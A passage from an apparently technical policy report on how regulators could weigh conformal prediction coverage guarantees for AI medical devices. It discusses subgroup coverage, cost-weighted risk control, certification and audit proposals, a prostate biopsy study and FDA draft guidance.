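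The paper reports that coverage fell more than one percentage point short in 57 of the 68 combinations. Its detailed results do not support the abstract's claim that thresholds shared by the whole population caused all 57 shortfalls. Shared thresholds fell short for 44% of the high-risk groups and separate thresholds for 71%, so the 57 appears to include combinations where either method failed.

With shared thresholds, coverage for groups defined by genetic risk or severity was 6.1 points below target on average. Coverage for demographic groups was on target on average, but it fell about five points short for people aged 80 or over and up to nine points short for those with the least education. A reviewer who had asked only about sex and race would have missed most of the problem. The figures for individual groups are uncertain. For example, the 82.5% coverage for ADNI participants with more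 severe dementia, against a 90% target, is based on 40 visits. The similar pattern in both cohorts is stronger evidence than the figure for any one group.

Zhong and colleagues identify two causes:

- **Heavy tails.** If large errors are more common in one group than in the population, a shared threshold is too low for that group, however much data the maker collects. The shortfall cannot exceed α(1−π)/π, where π is the group's share of the population. With a 90% target, a group that makes up half the population must have at least 80% coverage, but a group that makes up a tenth could have none.
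- **Rarity.** Separate thresholds need enough patients in each group. For a 95% target the minimum is 19, and below that the correct threshold is infinite. Zhong and colleagues considered an infinite range useless to doctors and substituted the group's largest score, which gives average coverage of n/(n+1). With four patients, that is 80%.

The second failure therefore comes from a practical shortcut, not from the theorem. Any maker who calibrates by group must decide what the device does when a group is too small, and a reviewer should ask what the maker chose. In the audit, separate thresholds covered only 57.8% of visits by ADNI participants with two copies of APOE4, against a target of 95%.

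The repair gives each group its own threshold, which deals with heavy tails. To address rarity, the researchers split the participants into ten parts and calibrated on scores from nine of them, scoring each person with a model that had not trained on that person. This raised the typical number of calibration visits per group from about 17 to 78. The repair also prevents a group's threshold from being lower than the shared one.

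For participants with more severe dementia, the repair raised coverage at the 95% target from 72.5% with separate thresholds alone to 95.0%. Their predicted ranges were 1.6 times as wide as those from a shared threshold. The repair reached the target for 91% of all the high-risk groups. The formal guarantee is weaker than these results because the method pools scores from several models. When the target is 1−α, it guarantees coverage of only about 1−2α, or 80% for a 90% target.

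The repair did not fully restore coverage for the rarest groups. ADNI participants with two copies of APOE4 reached 93.3% against the 95% target. Participants with at least one copy and more severe dementia had only about 12 calibration visits, and their coverage stayed near 91%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that adjusting thresholds cannot certify a group this small.

### Skin type and the length of the list

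*Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (Lu, Lemay and colleagues, 2021) studied a trade-off that matters for the skin-lesion device by comparing shared thresholds with separate ones for each skin type. The study used 16,577 clinical photographs of 114 skin conditions, labelled with the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin pigment.

At a 90% target, separate thresholds reduced the paper's measure of the coverage gap between skin types from 0.026 to 0.022–0.024, but raised its measure of the gap in list length from about 3.5 labels to 9.1–9.7. Both measures exaggerate the typical gap, because the printed formula sums the differences between all pairs of groups but divides by the number of groups, not pairs. The comparison still holds. Coverage was already nearly equal, and making it slightly more equal greatly increased the differences in list length. The lightest and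 darkest skin types had the longest lists. Only about 4% of the photographs showed the darkest type, so 500 similar patients would include about 20 with it, of whom two would have a malignant lesion.

Some studies presented as fairness evaluations do not report coverage for each subgroup. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti, 2025) breaks down list length by age and sex, and reports how often the true diagnosis is among the top two labels. It gives coverage only for whole datasets, so a group with low coverage could go unnoticed.

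### Equal coverage or equal lists

Lu and colleagues treat equal coverage as the fair outcome, and for some years most researchers in the field agreed. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) argue that equal coverage can make decisions less fair. When a model is less accurate for one group, equalising coverage lengthens that group's lists and shortens everyone else's. If people decide better with short lists, the group that was already harder to classify gets less help from them.

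They tested this in a preregistered randomised experiment with 600 paid online participants, 200 for each of three tasks. Participants identified a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, an occupation from a short biography, or an emotion from a voice recording. Within each task, 50 people got no help, 50 got lists made with a shared threshold, 50 got lists made with separate thresholds for each group, and 50 got lists made with a method that fixes the average list length. Each person answered 50 questions.

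The last column below compares how much the lists improved the odds of a correct answer for the groups that benefited most and least. A value of 1 means equal benefit. Each cell gives the result for a shared threshold, then for separate thresholds.

| Task (groups) | Largest coverage gap, percentage points | Largest gap in list length, labels | Ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (age of person shown) | 11.4 → 2.6 | 0.75 → 3.16 | 1.26 → 1.51 |
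| Biographies (sex) | 2.7 → 0.0 | 0.03 → 0.43 | 1.12 → 1.33 |
| Voices (sex) | 3.9 → 0.6 | 0.07 → 0.71 | 1.01 → 1.28 |

In all three tasks, separate thresholds made coverage more equal but benefits less equal. Compared with no help, the odds of a correct answer for photographs of older people were 8% higher with a shared threshold and 9% lower with separate ones, though neither difference was statistically significant. Cresswell and colleagues recommend aiming for equal list lengths instead of equal coverage.

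The experiment supports their criticism of equal coverage better than it supports this recommendation. In the biography task, the method that fixes the average length gave men and women lists whose average lengths differed by at most 0.01 labels, but the ratio of benefits was 1.34, slightly worse than with separate thresholds. The participants were also not experts, and they had to choose one answer, whereas a doctor who is unsure can order a biopsy.

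In *Beyond Procedure*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the first study, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the human participants with language models and added an income-prediction task. Benefits were again less equal when coverage was more equal, and more equal when list lengths were more equal. They advise against calibrating by demographic group and suggest calibrating by clusters of labels. The method that was less fair with people was also less fair with models, but the size of the gap differed. In the voice task, separate thresholds gave one group 79% more benefit than the other when models made the choices, compared with 28% when people did.

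Average list length can mislead too. Suppose that in group A, 80% of patients have moles and the rest have other lesions, with lists averaging 1.2 labels for moles and 3.2 for other lesions. In group B, 40% have moles, and the averages are 1.0 and 3.0. Group A has longer lists for both kinds of lesion, but its overall average is 1.6 labels against 2.2 for group B, because more of its patients have moles, which get shorter lists. *Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses such reversals and recommends comparing groups after reweighting them to a similar mix of cases. It also shows that equal coverage for two groups can hide large gaps within them, for example between men and women in the same occupation.

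For a device that can miss a cancer, a minimum coverage for each group should take priority over equal coverage or equal list lengths. With the same model, shortening the lists for the group it handles worst would leave more of that group's cancers off the lists. Exactly equal coverage is also unnecessary, because it can mean lowering coverage for patients who already had high coverage. The rule from the Alzheimer's audit avoids this by letting a group's threshold rise above the shared one but never fall below it. The harder group still gets longer lists under this rule, so the applicant should report list lengths by group. A large gap that remains after allowing for the mix of cases suggests that the model needs better training data for that group.

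### Groups the applicant should name in advance

The applicant should fix the list of groups before anyone looks at the test results, so that it can't leave out the groups that did badly. A fixed list also protects the applicant from false alarms. If a device has exactly 90% coverage for everyone, and a reviewer checks 20 separate groups of 25 patients, there is an 87% chance that at least one group will show coverage of 80% or less.

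For the skin-lesion device, the list should include:

- **Each dangerous diagnosis:** melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis.
- **Skin type,** with the darkest types reported separately even if they are rare.
- **Age band and sex.**
- **Body site.** *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026) found larger differences between body sites and between types of lesion than between demographic groups.
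- **Hospital and camera.**
- **Hard cases:** early melanomas, lesions on which the reference doctors disagreed, and each length of list, including lists with one label.
- **A few combinations where the harm would be greatest,** such as melanoma on dark skin.

The maker can set separate thresholds only for diagnoses and for groups that the device can recognise at the time of use, such as patients with a particular skin type. The maker can't set one for early melanomas, because nobody knows the stage beforehand, but it can measure their coverage in a test.

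The test needs enough patients in each group. To show with 95% confidence that the device covers at least 90% of melanomas, the maker could test it on 50 new melanoma patients, and the device would pass if it missed at most one. If a group is too small for a useful bound, the applicant should report the number of patients and the bound that number supports. The regulator can then ask for more data, or limit the claim to groups for which there is evidence.

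## Comparing the guarantee with the harm at stake

Suppose the maker replaced the skin-lesion device with a program that ignores the photograph. For nine patients in ten, chosen at random, it lists all seven diagnoses, and for the tenth it lists none. This program would be worthless, but it would pass the checks described so far because its coverage is 90% for every diagnosis, skin type, hospital and camera. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses a similar program, which alternates on a fixed cycle between including every possible answer and including none, as a baseline for checking coverage measures.

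Checking the length of the lists would expose this program but not a second problem, which is that coverage counts every miss equally. Omitting "mole" from the list for a patient with an ordinary mole may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, while omitting "melanoma" for a patient who has it may lead to death. When the dangerous outcome is rare, prediction sets can meet a 90% target while missing nearly every case of it. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention...*, tested ordinary conformal prediction on 15 datasets with two possible labels, the rarer of which was the more serious one to miss. In a dataset on heavy trucks, 1.7% of the records were failures of the air pressure system. With one type of model, the prediction sets met the 90% target overall but contained the true label for only 0.8% of the failures.

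### What a list implies for the person who acts on it

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, calculate how bad an action could be if the guarantee were all that a person knew. They start with the worst loss among the diagnoses on the list. If a diagnosis off the list would be worse, they add the difference, multiplied by the permitted miss rate α:

worst-case expected loss = worst on list + α × (worst off list − worst on list)

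Suppose the list contains only "mole", and the doctor can order a biopsy or send the patient home. A biopsy causes 2 units of harm whatever the lesion is. Sending the patient home causes no harm if the lesion is harmless and 100 units if it is melanoma. With α = 0.1, the worst-case expected loss of sending the patient home is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the biopsy is better. A doctor who relied on the guarantee alone would biopsy everyone. Sending this patient home is better only when the miss rate is below 2%.

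The formula assumes that the miss rate applies to each patient, which no useful distribution-free guarantee can ensure. Wang and Dobriban therefore also tested their approach on chest X-rays, with four possible diagnoses and four actions. When they multiplied the penalties for serious mistakes by ten, a rule based only on the diagnoses on the list did much worse as the permitted miss rate rose. Their method almost eliminated the worst mistakes, such as taking no action for pneumonia.

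### Giving each miss a weight

A maker can build the difference in harm into the guarantee by weighting each diagnosis by the loss when the list omits it. Bates and colleagues prove that, if the model's probabilities were exact, including each diagnosis whose weight times its probability reaches a cut-off would give the shortest lists for a given average loss. Inexact probabilities make the lists longer than necessary but do not invalidate the guarantee.

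Suppose the weight is 1 for melanoma, 0.2 for basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis, and 0.01 for the four harmless conditions, and that the average loss may be at most 0.01. The maker uses conformal risk control, which here counts the new patient as a loss of 1. Suppose the least cautious cut-off that meets the limit is 0.003, and a diagnosis enters the list when its probability times its weight reaches that cut-off. Melanoma then enters when the model gives it a probability of at least 0.3%, the other two dangerous diagnoses at 1.5%, and a harmless one at 30%. Under the ordinary threshold, assume every diagnosis enters at 10%.

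| Diagnosis | Calibration patients | Weight | Misses, ordinary threshold | Misses, weighted cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 50 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Basal cell carcinoma or actinic keratosis | 75 | 0.2 | 9 | 5 |
| Four harmless conditions | 375 | 0.01 | 20 | 60 |
| All patients | 500 | | 49 | 67 |
| Average loss, with the correction | | | 0.046 | 0.009 |

The weighted device covers 86.6% of the calibration patients, compared with 90.2% for the ordinary one, but misses 18 fewer melanomas. When the model gives a patient scores of 0.62 for mole, 0.19 for benign keratosis, 0.08 for melanoma and 0.01 for each of the other dangerous diagnoses, the ordinary list contains mole and benign keratosis, while the weighted list contains mole and melanoma.

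This loss ignores false alarms, so a device that listed all seven diagnoses for everyone would have a loss of zero. With a cut-off of 0.3%, melanoma will appear on many lists where it does not belong, and the applicant should report how many. Changing the cut-off can only reduce missed melanomas by increasing false alarms, or the reverse, whereas a better model can reduce both. Common training methods penalise some errors heavily because a disease is rare, not because it is dangerous. *Risk-Calibrated Learning* (2026) instead accounts for the clinical harm of each type of misdiagnosis during training. On skin-lesion benchmarks, its method cut the rate of critical errors by up to 53.7% compared with standard training methods.

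The share of melanomas that a limit of 0.01 allows the device to miss also depends on the clinic. If one patient in ten has melanoma, an average loss of 0.01 allows the device to miss at most a tenth of melanomas. The same limit allows it to miss every melanoma in a family practice where one patient in a hundred has the disease. Bates and colleagues write that a doctor could safely exclude diagnoses that are not on a risk-controlled list, which is true only if the weights and the limit suit the clinic. Where missing one diagnosis would do far more harm than other errors, a separate limit for that diagnosis, as in the label-conditional guarantee, is easier to check and does not depend on how common the disease is.

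Larger weights require more calibration data. *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) gives the minimum number of calibration cases for conformal risk control as B/α − 1, where B is the largest possible loss. That is 99 patients here, but it rises to 999 if melanoma's weight becomes 10 and the limit stays the same. The guarantee is still an average over calibration sets. For the one device on sale, the losses in the table support a limit of about 0.021 with 95% confidence, using a tighter form of Hoeffding's inequality from Bates and colleagues. They estimate that a maker needs a few thousand cases to control risk at 0.01 without making the lists much longer than necessary.

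### Who chooses the limit

None of the weights in this example came from data. More elaborate losses involve more such choices. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026) concerns systems that ask questions before making a diagnosis. Its loss combines penalties for a wrong leading diagnosis and for omitting serious alternatives. Somebody has to decide how much each part counts and how severe each disease is.

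The limit on how many missed melanomas people will tolerate is a public value judgement, and measurement can then show whether a device stays within it. If the maker both sets the limit and judges whether its device meets it, it can choose a limit that the device already meets.

Levy and Perl propose a certification procedure that separates setting the acceptable risk from testing the system. First, a public authority fixes an acceptable failure probability δ and an operating domain ε, the range of variation in inputs over which the system must behave consistently. It publishes both in advance, with reasons that the people affected can contest. The developer then tests the system with RoMA and gRoMA, the robustness methods described earlier, and the system passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate is at most δ. Outside bodies can audit the result by repeating the test. Levy and Perl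 compare δ to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents society accepts in exchange for mobility.

Levy and Perl argue that the EU AI Act and the main US framework for AI risk require developers to manage risk without specifying how much is acceptable. Aviation standards allow one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a figure experts reached after decades of deliberation. For tasks such as emergency triage, Levy and Perl acknowledge that there is no consensus on acceptable risk and no accident record from which to derive one.

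Separating the two decisions is a good idea, and it does not require RoMA. An authority could set a limit on missed melanomas and have an assessor check whether the system meets it, using an exact binomial bound on data from new patients. RoMA can undermine the separation. When its scores do not fit a normal curve, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing ε until they do, and marking the rest of the domain as uncertified. The authority should choose ε to reflect what the system will encounter in use, but this remedy makes the choice depend partly on whether the scores fit a normal curve.

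### The braking case study

Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an automatic emergency braking system that uses a camera to detect pedestrians. The authority sets δ at 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation and divides it among three sources of failure: glare, scratches on the lens, and electronic noise from ageing sensors. Each source i has a weight ωᵢ for how often the vehicle meets it, and the total must stay within the budget:

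Σ ωᵢ · P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ δ

Sensor noise is always present, so its weight is 1. Levy and Perl give no numbers for the other two weights. If glare affected 5% of driving and scratches 1%, and each problem received a third of the budget, the permitted failure rates would be about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ under sensor noise, 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ under glare and 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ with a scratched lens. The developer then has a separate target for each problem, and a failed test shows which problem to address in retraining.

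Levy and Perl call their braking case study a proof of concept. They did not test a braking system or report a sample size or failure rate, and they leave the certification of a real system to future work. The case study therefore does not fully support their conclusion that the procedure "produces a concrete, auditable certificate."

The proposed measurement also does not match the limit. The limit is per hour, but gRoMA's result is per disturbed image, and a camera that takes 30 frames a second records 108,000 images an hour. Levy and Perl suggest calculating the sample size from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives more than 10¹⁸ images at 99% confidence. gRoMA also starts from images that the network already classifies correctly, so it does not count a failure to detect a pedestrian in good light through a clean lens.

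Levy and Perl acknowledge other limits. A badly chosen ε could certify a system against the wrong hazards, and random sampling could miss a small region of inputs where the network fails badly. The certificate no longer applies if conditions move outside the domain, and it does not cover attackers, fairness or explainability. Industry has not yet adopted RoMA, and it lacks the decades of use that aviation's software standards have had.

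### When the real mix of uses differs

A limit on the failure rate is incomplete without a statement of which cases it covers. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) proposes that makers file a "conformance claim" that identifies a frozen version of the system, the mix of situations it will meet, and the maximum failure rate for that mix. The claim also states the confidence levels for certification and later monitoring, when it expires, and what will replace the system if it lapses. Certification uses the exact binomial bound. For a limit of 5% at 97.5% confidence, an audit of 400 cases allows at most 11 failures.

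The auditor draws cases from the mix of situations that the maker declares, so a maker who declares too many easy cases gets an easier test. In simulations, deVadoss created 500 deployments, each with eight kinds of situation and failure rates between 1% and 12%. The true overall failure rate was above 5% in 421 of them. These 421 passed the audit 0.2% of the time when makers declared the mix honestly, and 45.7% of the time when makers declared the mix most favorable to them.

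Suppose the maker of the skin-lesion device declares that one patient in ten has melanoma, then sells it to a cancer clinic where three in ten do. deVadoss proves that the failure rate can be wrong by at most the share of cases misdeclared, here 20%, times the gap between the highest and lowest failure rates. If the device misses 40% of melanomas and 6.7% of everything else, the gap is 33.3 percentage points. The maximum error is then 6.7 points, which equals the drop from 90% to 83.3% coverage in the earlier example of changed prevalence.

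One remedy is to fine makers according to the squared difference between the declared and actual mixes. In the simulations, a large enough fine brought the 45.7% back down to about 0.2%, although no finite fine makes every maker fully honest. This remedy also requires someone other than the maker, probably the hospitals for this device, to observe the actual mix.

The auditor can also draw cases secretly from ordinary use. In another simulation, a system with a true failure rate of 6% detected every audit case and failed 60% less often on those cases. It passed 74% of audits, compared with 0.2% when the auditor drew the cases secretly.

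All of these results are simulated. deVadoss also counts every failure equally and calls severity weights a straightforward extension. Until a regulator adds them, a conformance claim, like a coverage guarantee, does not distinguish minor failures from severe ones.

### The guarantee as a pass/fail certificate

The most ambitious use of a guarantee is to base approval on it alone. Applicants then know the standard in advance, and anyone can repeat the test. Levy and Perl contrast this with requirements for oversight logs and appointed safety officers, which involve no claim about the system's behaviour that a test could disprove. Certification by guarantee also suits an agency that cannot inspect a model's internals, and it places responsibility on the developer instead of on users who cannot check the system.

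However, the certificate covers only the overall failure rate, which can be low even when a small group's rate is high. Suppose a group that makes up 1% of cases has a failure rate of 15%, while everyone else has a rate of 2%. deVadoss calculates that the system would pass a 400-case audit with a 5% limit about 85% of the time. A proper guarantee for the small group would take about 31,200 cases if the auditor sampled each group in proportion to its share of cases.

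Applicants can also try again after failing. deVadoss simulated 24 rounds of certification in which some systems were exactly at the limit and should not have passed. Repeating the same test each time let at least one of them through in 23% of simulations. Halving the permitted error rate after each round reduced this to 1%, but acceptable systems then passed only 21% of the time. A regulator who uses a pass mark therefore needs a record of every attempt.

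A pass mark is most defensible when it applies to a specific harm that an assessor can count and is one of several conditions for approval. A limit on missed melanomas is a good candidate, unlike a limit on overall coverage.

### The guarantee as one item of evidence

A guarantee can instead support one step in a wider safety argument. Bellotti and Zhao's case for conformal methods in AI governance fits this role best. They argue that reliable uncertainty figures help users avoid trusting a system too much or too little, and give regulators something to check. The same methods can detect changes in a population, flag unusual inputs and reveal groups with poor coverage.

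In a test on skin-lesion images, ordinary conformal prediction met its coverage target overall. Coverage was above the target for women aged 40 or under with moles, but well below it for men over 70 with benign keratosis. Using separate thresholds brought coverage for both groups closer to the target but made the lists of possible diagnoses longer.

Bellotti and Zhao also list the risks for which they offer no conformal remedy: biased predictions, a badly specified objective, and security or privacy failures. A safety argument needs other evidence to address those risks. They add that developers should still measure coverage on real data, because a programming error can invalidate the guarantee.

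Some of Bellotti and Zhao's claims are too optimistic. They expect an unusual case to produce a long list of possible labels, which would act as a warning, but in Eniolade's kidney-disease study logistic regression gave each patient from the unfamiliar hospital only one label. A separate check for unusual inputs is safer, and Bellotti and Zhao describe one that detected abnormal ship movements with few false alarms. They also say a 95% prediction set means that a named patient has a 95% probability of having one of two diseases, which a marginal guarantee does not support.

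The main objection to this role is that it leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgement. Two reviewers may give the same figure different weight, and a precise percentage can make a weak file look strong. Requiring the applicant to connect the guarantee to a named hazard helps. If the hazard is that a doctor sends a patient with melanoma home, the applicant's argument has to cover how often the list omits melanoma, what doctors do when melanoma is listed, and whether patients return if a lesion changes. The conformal guarantee is evidence only for the first of these.

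### The guarantee as a run-time control

The third possibility is to use prediction sets during operation to decide which cases a person reviews. In the study by Singh and colleagues, the system acted alone when the set contained exactly one label and otherwise passed the case to a reviewer. Separate thresholds for each label raised average coverage of the rare outcome from 30.5% to 92.2%, and 38% of cases went to review.

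They set the cost of a missed rare case at 10, a false alarm at 1 and a human review at 0.5. A version that took these costs into account averaged 0.31 per case, compared with 0.51 for a model that never sent cases to review and used a cut-off chosen to minimise cost. Their summary table gives only 0.021 for a version that sent 72% of cases to review. That figure can't include the cost of review, which alone would add 0.36 per case.

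A regulator also has to ask who will review the cases. If a clinic takes 100 photographs a day and each review lasts ten minutes, reviewing 38% of them takes more than six hours and reviewing 72% takes twelve. Singh and colleagues warn that reviewers get tired and queues grow, and they find that the savings disappear if reviewers make mistakes in 18% of cases or more. They suggest raising the permitted miss rate when there are too few reviewers, so that fewer cases need review. This would weaken the guarantee when the clinic is busiest, so a regulator should cap the permitted miss rate.

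Counting only the system's failures leaves out the losses from using a fallback. In one of deVadoss's simulations, a system's failure rate jumped to 20%. Monitoring the system and switching to a fallback cut the average number of failures from 220 to 41. But if each task handled by the fallback caused more than 0.19 times the loss of one failure, the total loss was higher than if the system had been left running.

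The most serious weakness of this role is that a confident mistake never reaches the reviewer. Suppose a device with 90% coverage gives 60% of patients a single diagnosis and acts on it without review. If all the misses are among those patients, one in six of the unreviewed diagnoses is wrong. The coverage guarantee allows this, so the applicant should test the cases that the device decides without review. If the device diagnosed 300 of 500 new patients this way and got six wrong, the applicant could say with 95% confidence that at most 3.9% of such diagnoses are wrong. The regulator would still need to know how many of those six patients had melanoma.

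## Weighing a guarantee in medical device review

Regulators may well first encounter a conformal guarantee in a device that decides clear cases itself and refers the rest to a doctor. A study of prostate biopsies shows the kind of evidence that could support such a device, and where that evidence would fall short of what regulators ask for.

### The prostate biopsy study

Pathologists diagnose prostate cancer by examining thin cores of tissue under a microscope. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, added conformal prediction to an AI system that reads scanned images of these cores. They trained the system on 6,951 biopsies from a screening trial in Stockholm and used 837 biopsies from another 123 men for calibration. They set separate thresholds for cancer and benign tissue,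 with a target of 99.9% coverage. The system gave a label as its answer if it was the only one in the prediction set, and flagged the biopsy for a pathologist if the set contained both labels.

| Test biopsies | Number | Errors without conformal prediction | Errors with it | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same laboratory and scanners | 794 | 14 (2%) | 1 (0.1%) | 175 (22%) |
| Rare tissue types | 179 | 44 (25%) | 3 (2%) | 143 (80%) |

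Flagging most of the unfamiliar tissue prevented many errors. But the error rates in the table are shares of all biopsies, including those the system never answered. Of the 36 rare biopsies it answered, it got three wrong, or 8%. It answered only two of the 108 benign samples in this group, and both answers were wrong.

Olsson and colleagues compare the 0.1% error rate with a rate of 2% reported for pathologists. This comparison favors the system because it leaves out the 175 flagged biopsies, which a pathologist would still have to read. If the pathologist got 2% of those wrong, the combined error rate would be about 0.6%. It could be higher, because the flagged biopsies are probably harder than average.

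The 99.9% target also needs more calibration data than the study had. With a separate threshold for each label, the standard rule requires at least 999 calibration cases per label. The study had 366 cancers and 471 benign biopsies, so the rule would have put both labels in every set and flagged every biopsy. The formula in the paper omits the "+1" for the new case, which would explain how the system could answer 78% of biopsies correctly with a single label. Under that formula, the system rules out cancer whenever the biopsy fits the label worse than all 366 calibration cancers did. This can happen to about one cancer in 367, so the method supports a guarantee of about 99.7% for cancer, and even that assumes several biopsies from the same man are independent. The test result is weaker evidence still, because one miss among 354 cancers gives an upper limit of 1.3% on the miss rate with 95%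 confidence, again if the biopsies are independent.

The system also graded the 354 cancers on a five-point severity scale, with one experienced pathologist's grade as the reference. Without conformal prediction, 33% of its grades were wrong. With a 67% coverage target, 28% of the prediction sets contained only wrong grades and 20% contained the right grade along with others. With an 80% target, those figures were 18% and 43%. The 28% and 18% exclude a few empty sets, but the miss rates stay within the 33% and 20% allowed by the targets when those are included.

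For the mildest grade, the 67% target raised the error rate to 28%, from 15% for the system alone, because it permitted more misses than the system would have made by itself. Raising the target for that grade to 85% lowered the overall error rate to 20%. The researchers report this change on the same test biopsies that had revealed the problem, so a regulator would want to see it confirmed on new ones.

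The researchers used 449 slides scanned on two makes of scanner. Coverage held when they trained and tested the system on images from the same make, but when they tested it on images from the other make, it missed more true labels than permitted at every confidence level. The guarantee also failed on 330 slides from a different laboratory and on 1,220 from a hospital in Stavanger, Norway. A statistical test that compared the system's outputs with those from the calibration set could detect the three differences with samples of 49, 10 and 12 slides respectively. This test is separate from the guarantee, and a hospital could run it on a batch of slides before it starts using such a device.

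### What the FDA's draft guidance asks for

The FDA issued its draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025 and has not finalized it as of December 2026. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put its completion on the "B-list", for documents the agency would publish if resources allowed. Taylor reports that the fiscal 2027 list, published on 1 October 2026, moved it up to the top priorities. A reviewer can use the draft as a guide to what the agency expects. Even the final version will only make recommendations, and applicants will be free to propose other approaches.

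The draft's preference for test data from outside sites would be a serious problem for the prostate system. The system's best result came from the laboratory that supplied the training data, and its guarantee failed at the other two. An applicant with this evidence could support a 99.9% claim only at the original laboratory.

Some of the draft's statistical requests are stricter than the calculations used so far in this report's example. The FDA usually judges a study's main result by its two-sided 95% confidence interval and does not generally accept a conclusion based on the observed rate alone. To show at least 90% coverage by this standard, the skin-lesion device could miss no more than 36 of 500 new patients, instead of 38. A device with true coverage of exactly 90% would almost always fail. A device would need true coverage of about 93.6% to have an 80% chance of passing.

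The draft recommends analysing results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, site and equipment. A group needs to be large enough for a firm conclusion only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it, such as "covers at least 90% of melanomas". With 50 melanoma patients, the device would pass the two-sided standard only if it missed none, and a device that truly covers 98% of melanomas would do that 36% of the time. With 200 melanoma patients, it could miss up to 11 and still pass, so the same device would almost certainly pass.

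Under the draft, confidence intervals should account for the correlation between observations from the same patient if the test includes several per patient. The baseline test in the prostate study used 794 biopsies from 123 men, so an interval that treated the biopsies as independent would be too narrow.

For software that rejects poor-quality inputs, the FDA also recommends reporting the share of rejected cases and repeating the analysis as if the device had got them all wrong. The draft compares two imaginary phone apps for skin disease that use the same diagnostic model. The app that rejects more photographs appears more accurate, partly because it has rejected difficult cases. If the skin-lesion device rejects 40 of 540 photographs and misses 36 of the remaining 500, its coverage is 92.8% on the photographs it accepted but 85.9% in the worst case. The same check would help with any device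 that flags hard cases, since those cases are also excluded from its error rate.

The maker should also describe how uncertain the reference diagnoses are and how much the doctors who supplied them disagree. Olsson and colleagues had a good way to examine this for cancer grades, using 87 biopsies that 23 specialists had each graded. The prediction sets contained 65% of the specialists' individual grades with the 67% target and 83% with the 80% target. The spread of grades in the sets was therefore similar to the spread of expert opinion. Agreement with experts is a weaker result than agreement with the patient's true condition, and the maker should say which one it measured.

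Coverage does not guarantee repeatability. The draft mentions that the output of phone-based skin-lesion analysers may change with the lighting or the angle of the photograph. Such a device could list melanoma and mole for one photograph of a lesion, then only mole for another taken a minute later, and still reach 90% coverage over all patients. The maker could test for this by having different people photograph the same lesions and reporting how often the lists change.

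The maker should explain in the software description how it calibrated the model's output, including whether it corrected the model's probabilities, set a conformal threshold or did both. The draft also calls for a public summary that describes the "statistical confidence level of predictions". A coverage figure could help here, but only if the maker states exactly what it means.

For devices that help doctors interpret medical images, the main evidence usually comes from a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the device. A coverage claim cannot replace a reader study. A device's list of possible diagnoses might include melanoma for 98% of the patients who have it and still not help, if melanoma appears on so many other patients' lists that doctors start to ignore it.

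### Recalibration as a planned change

A new threshold changes the output of an authorised device, so a maker who expects to recalibrate should ask for permission in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the August 2025 version of guidance finalised by that January, explains how. The maker submits a plan that describes the intended modifications, how they will be developed, validated and introduced, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the maker can then introduce each covered change without a new marketing application, though some modifications will still need one.

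Recalibration suits this arrangement well because the maker can write down the whole procedure beforehand. In the monitoring example, the alarm came at the end of month 9, with diagnoses still pending for the 200 patients from months 8 and 9. A plan for this situation could contain four rules:

- **The change.** The maker may reset the threshold. The model, the seven diagnoses, the intended patients and the 90% target stay the same.
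- **The calculation.** The new threshold is the 188th smallest of the 200 new scores, which gives 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90%.
- **The test.** The maker tries the new threshold on 200 patients from months 10 and 11. The device passes if it misses no more than 21, which shows with 95% confidence that its miss rate is at most 15%.
- **The limits.** If the device fails the test, or if its lists become longer than an agreed average, the maker stops and consults the FDA.

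The limit on list length matters because recalibration can hide a decline in the model's performance. If the new phones make every lesion look alike, the maker can still restore 90% coverage by listing almost every diagnosis. The plan should also require extra melanoma patients, because if one patient in ten has melanoma, a test of 200 patients would include only about 20 with the disease.

Diagnoses take two months, so the last test results would arrive at the end of month 13, four months after the alarm. The plan needs to cover what doctors do in the meantime. It might also exclude changes that are harder to specify in advance. For instance, if the maker wants to sell the device to a cancer clinic with different patients, the reviewer should expect new evidence before the sale.

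The FDA's power to require monitoring depends on a device's route to market. According to the 2025 draft, the agency does not generally require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) device unless the rules for that device type include one. It may require a plan for a new device type that comes through the de novo route, or as a condition of premarket approval. A reviewer who thinks a coverage claim is safe only with monitoring should therefore check early whether the FDA can require it.

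### Generative AI devices

The skin-lesion device chooses from seven fixed diagnoses, but a generative device that writes free-text reports has no such list, and two differently worded reports may both be correct. FDA (2026) published a discussion paper about these generative devices on 18 August and invited comments until 19 October. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and counts 26 questions in it. The agency had received more than 500 comments by November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

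The FDA asks about evaluating devices through a "competency assessment" inspired by the training of doctors. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* describes two parts, benchmark tests outside the clinic and then clinical confirmation. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the amount of evidence the agency expects would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm an incorrect output could do.

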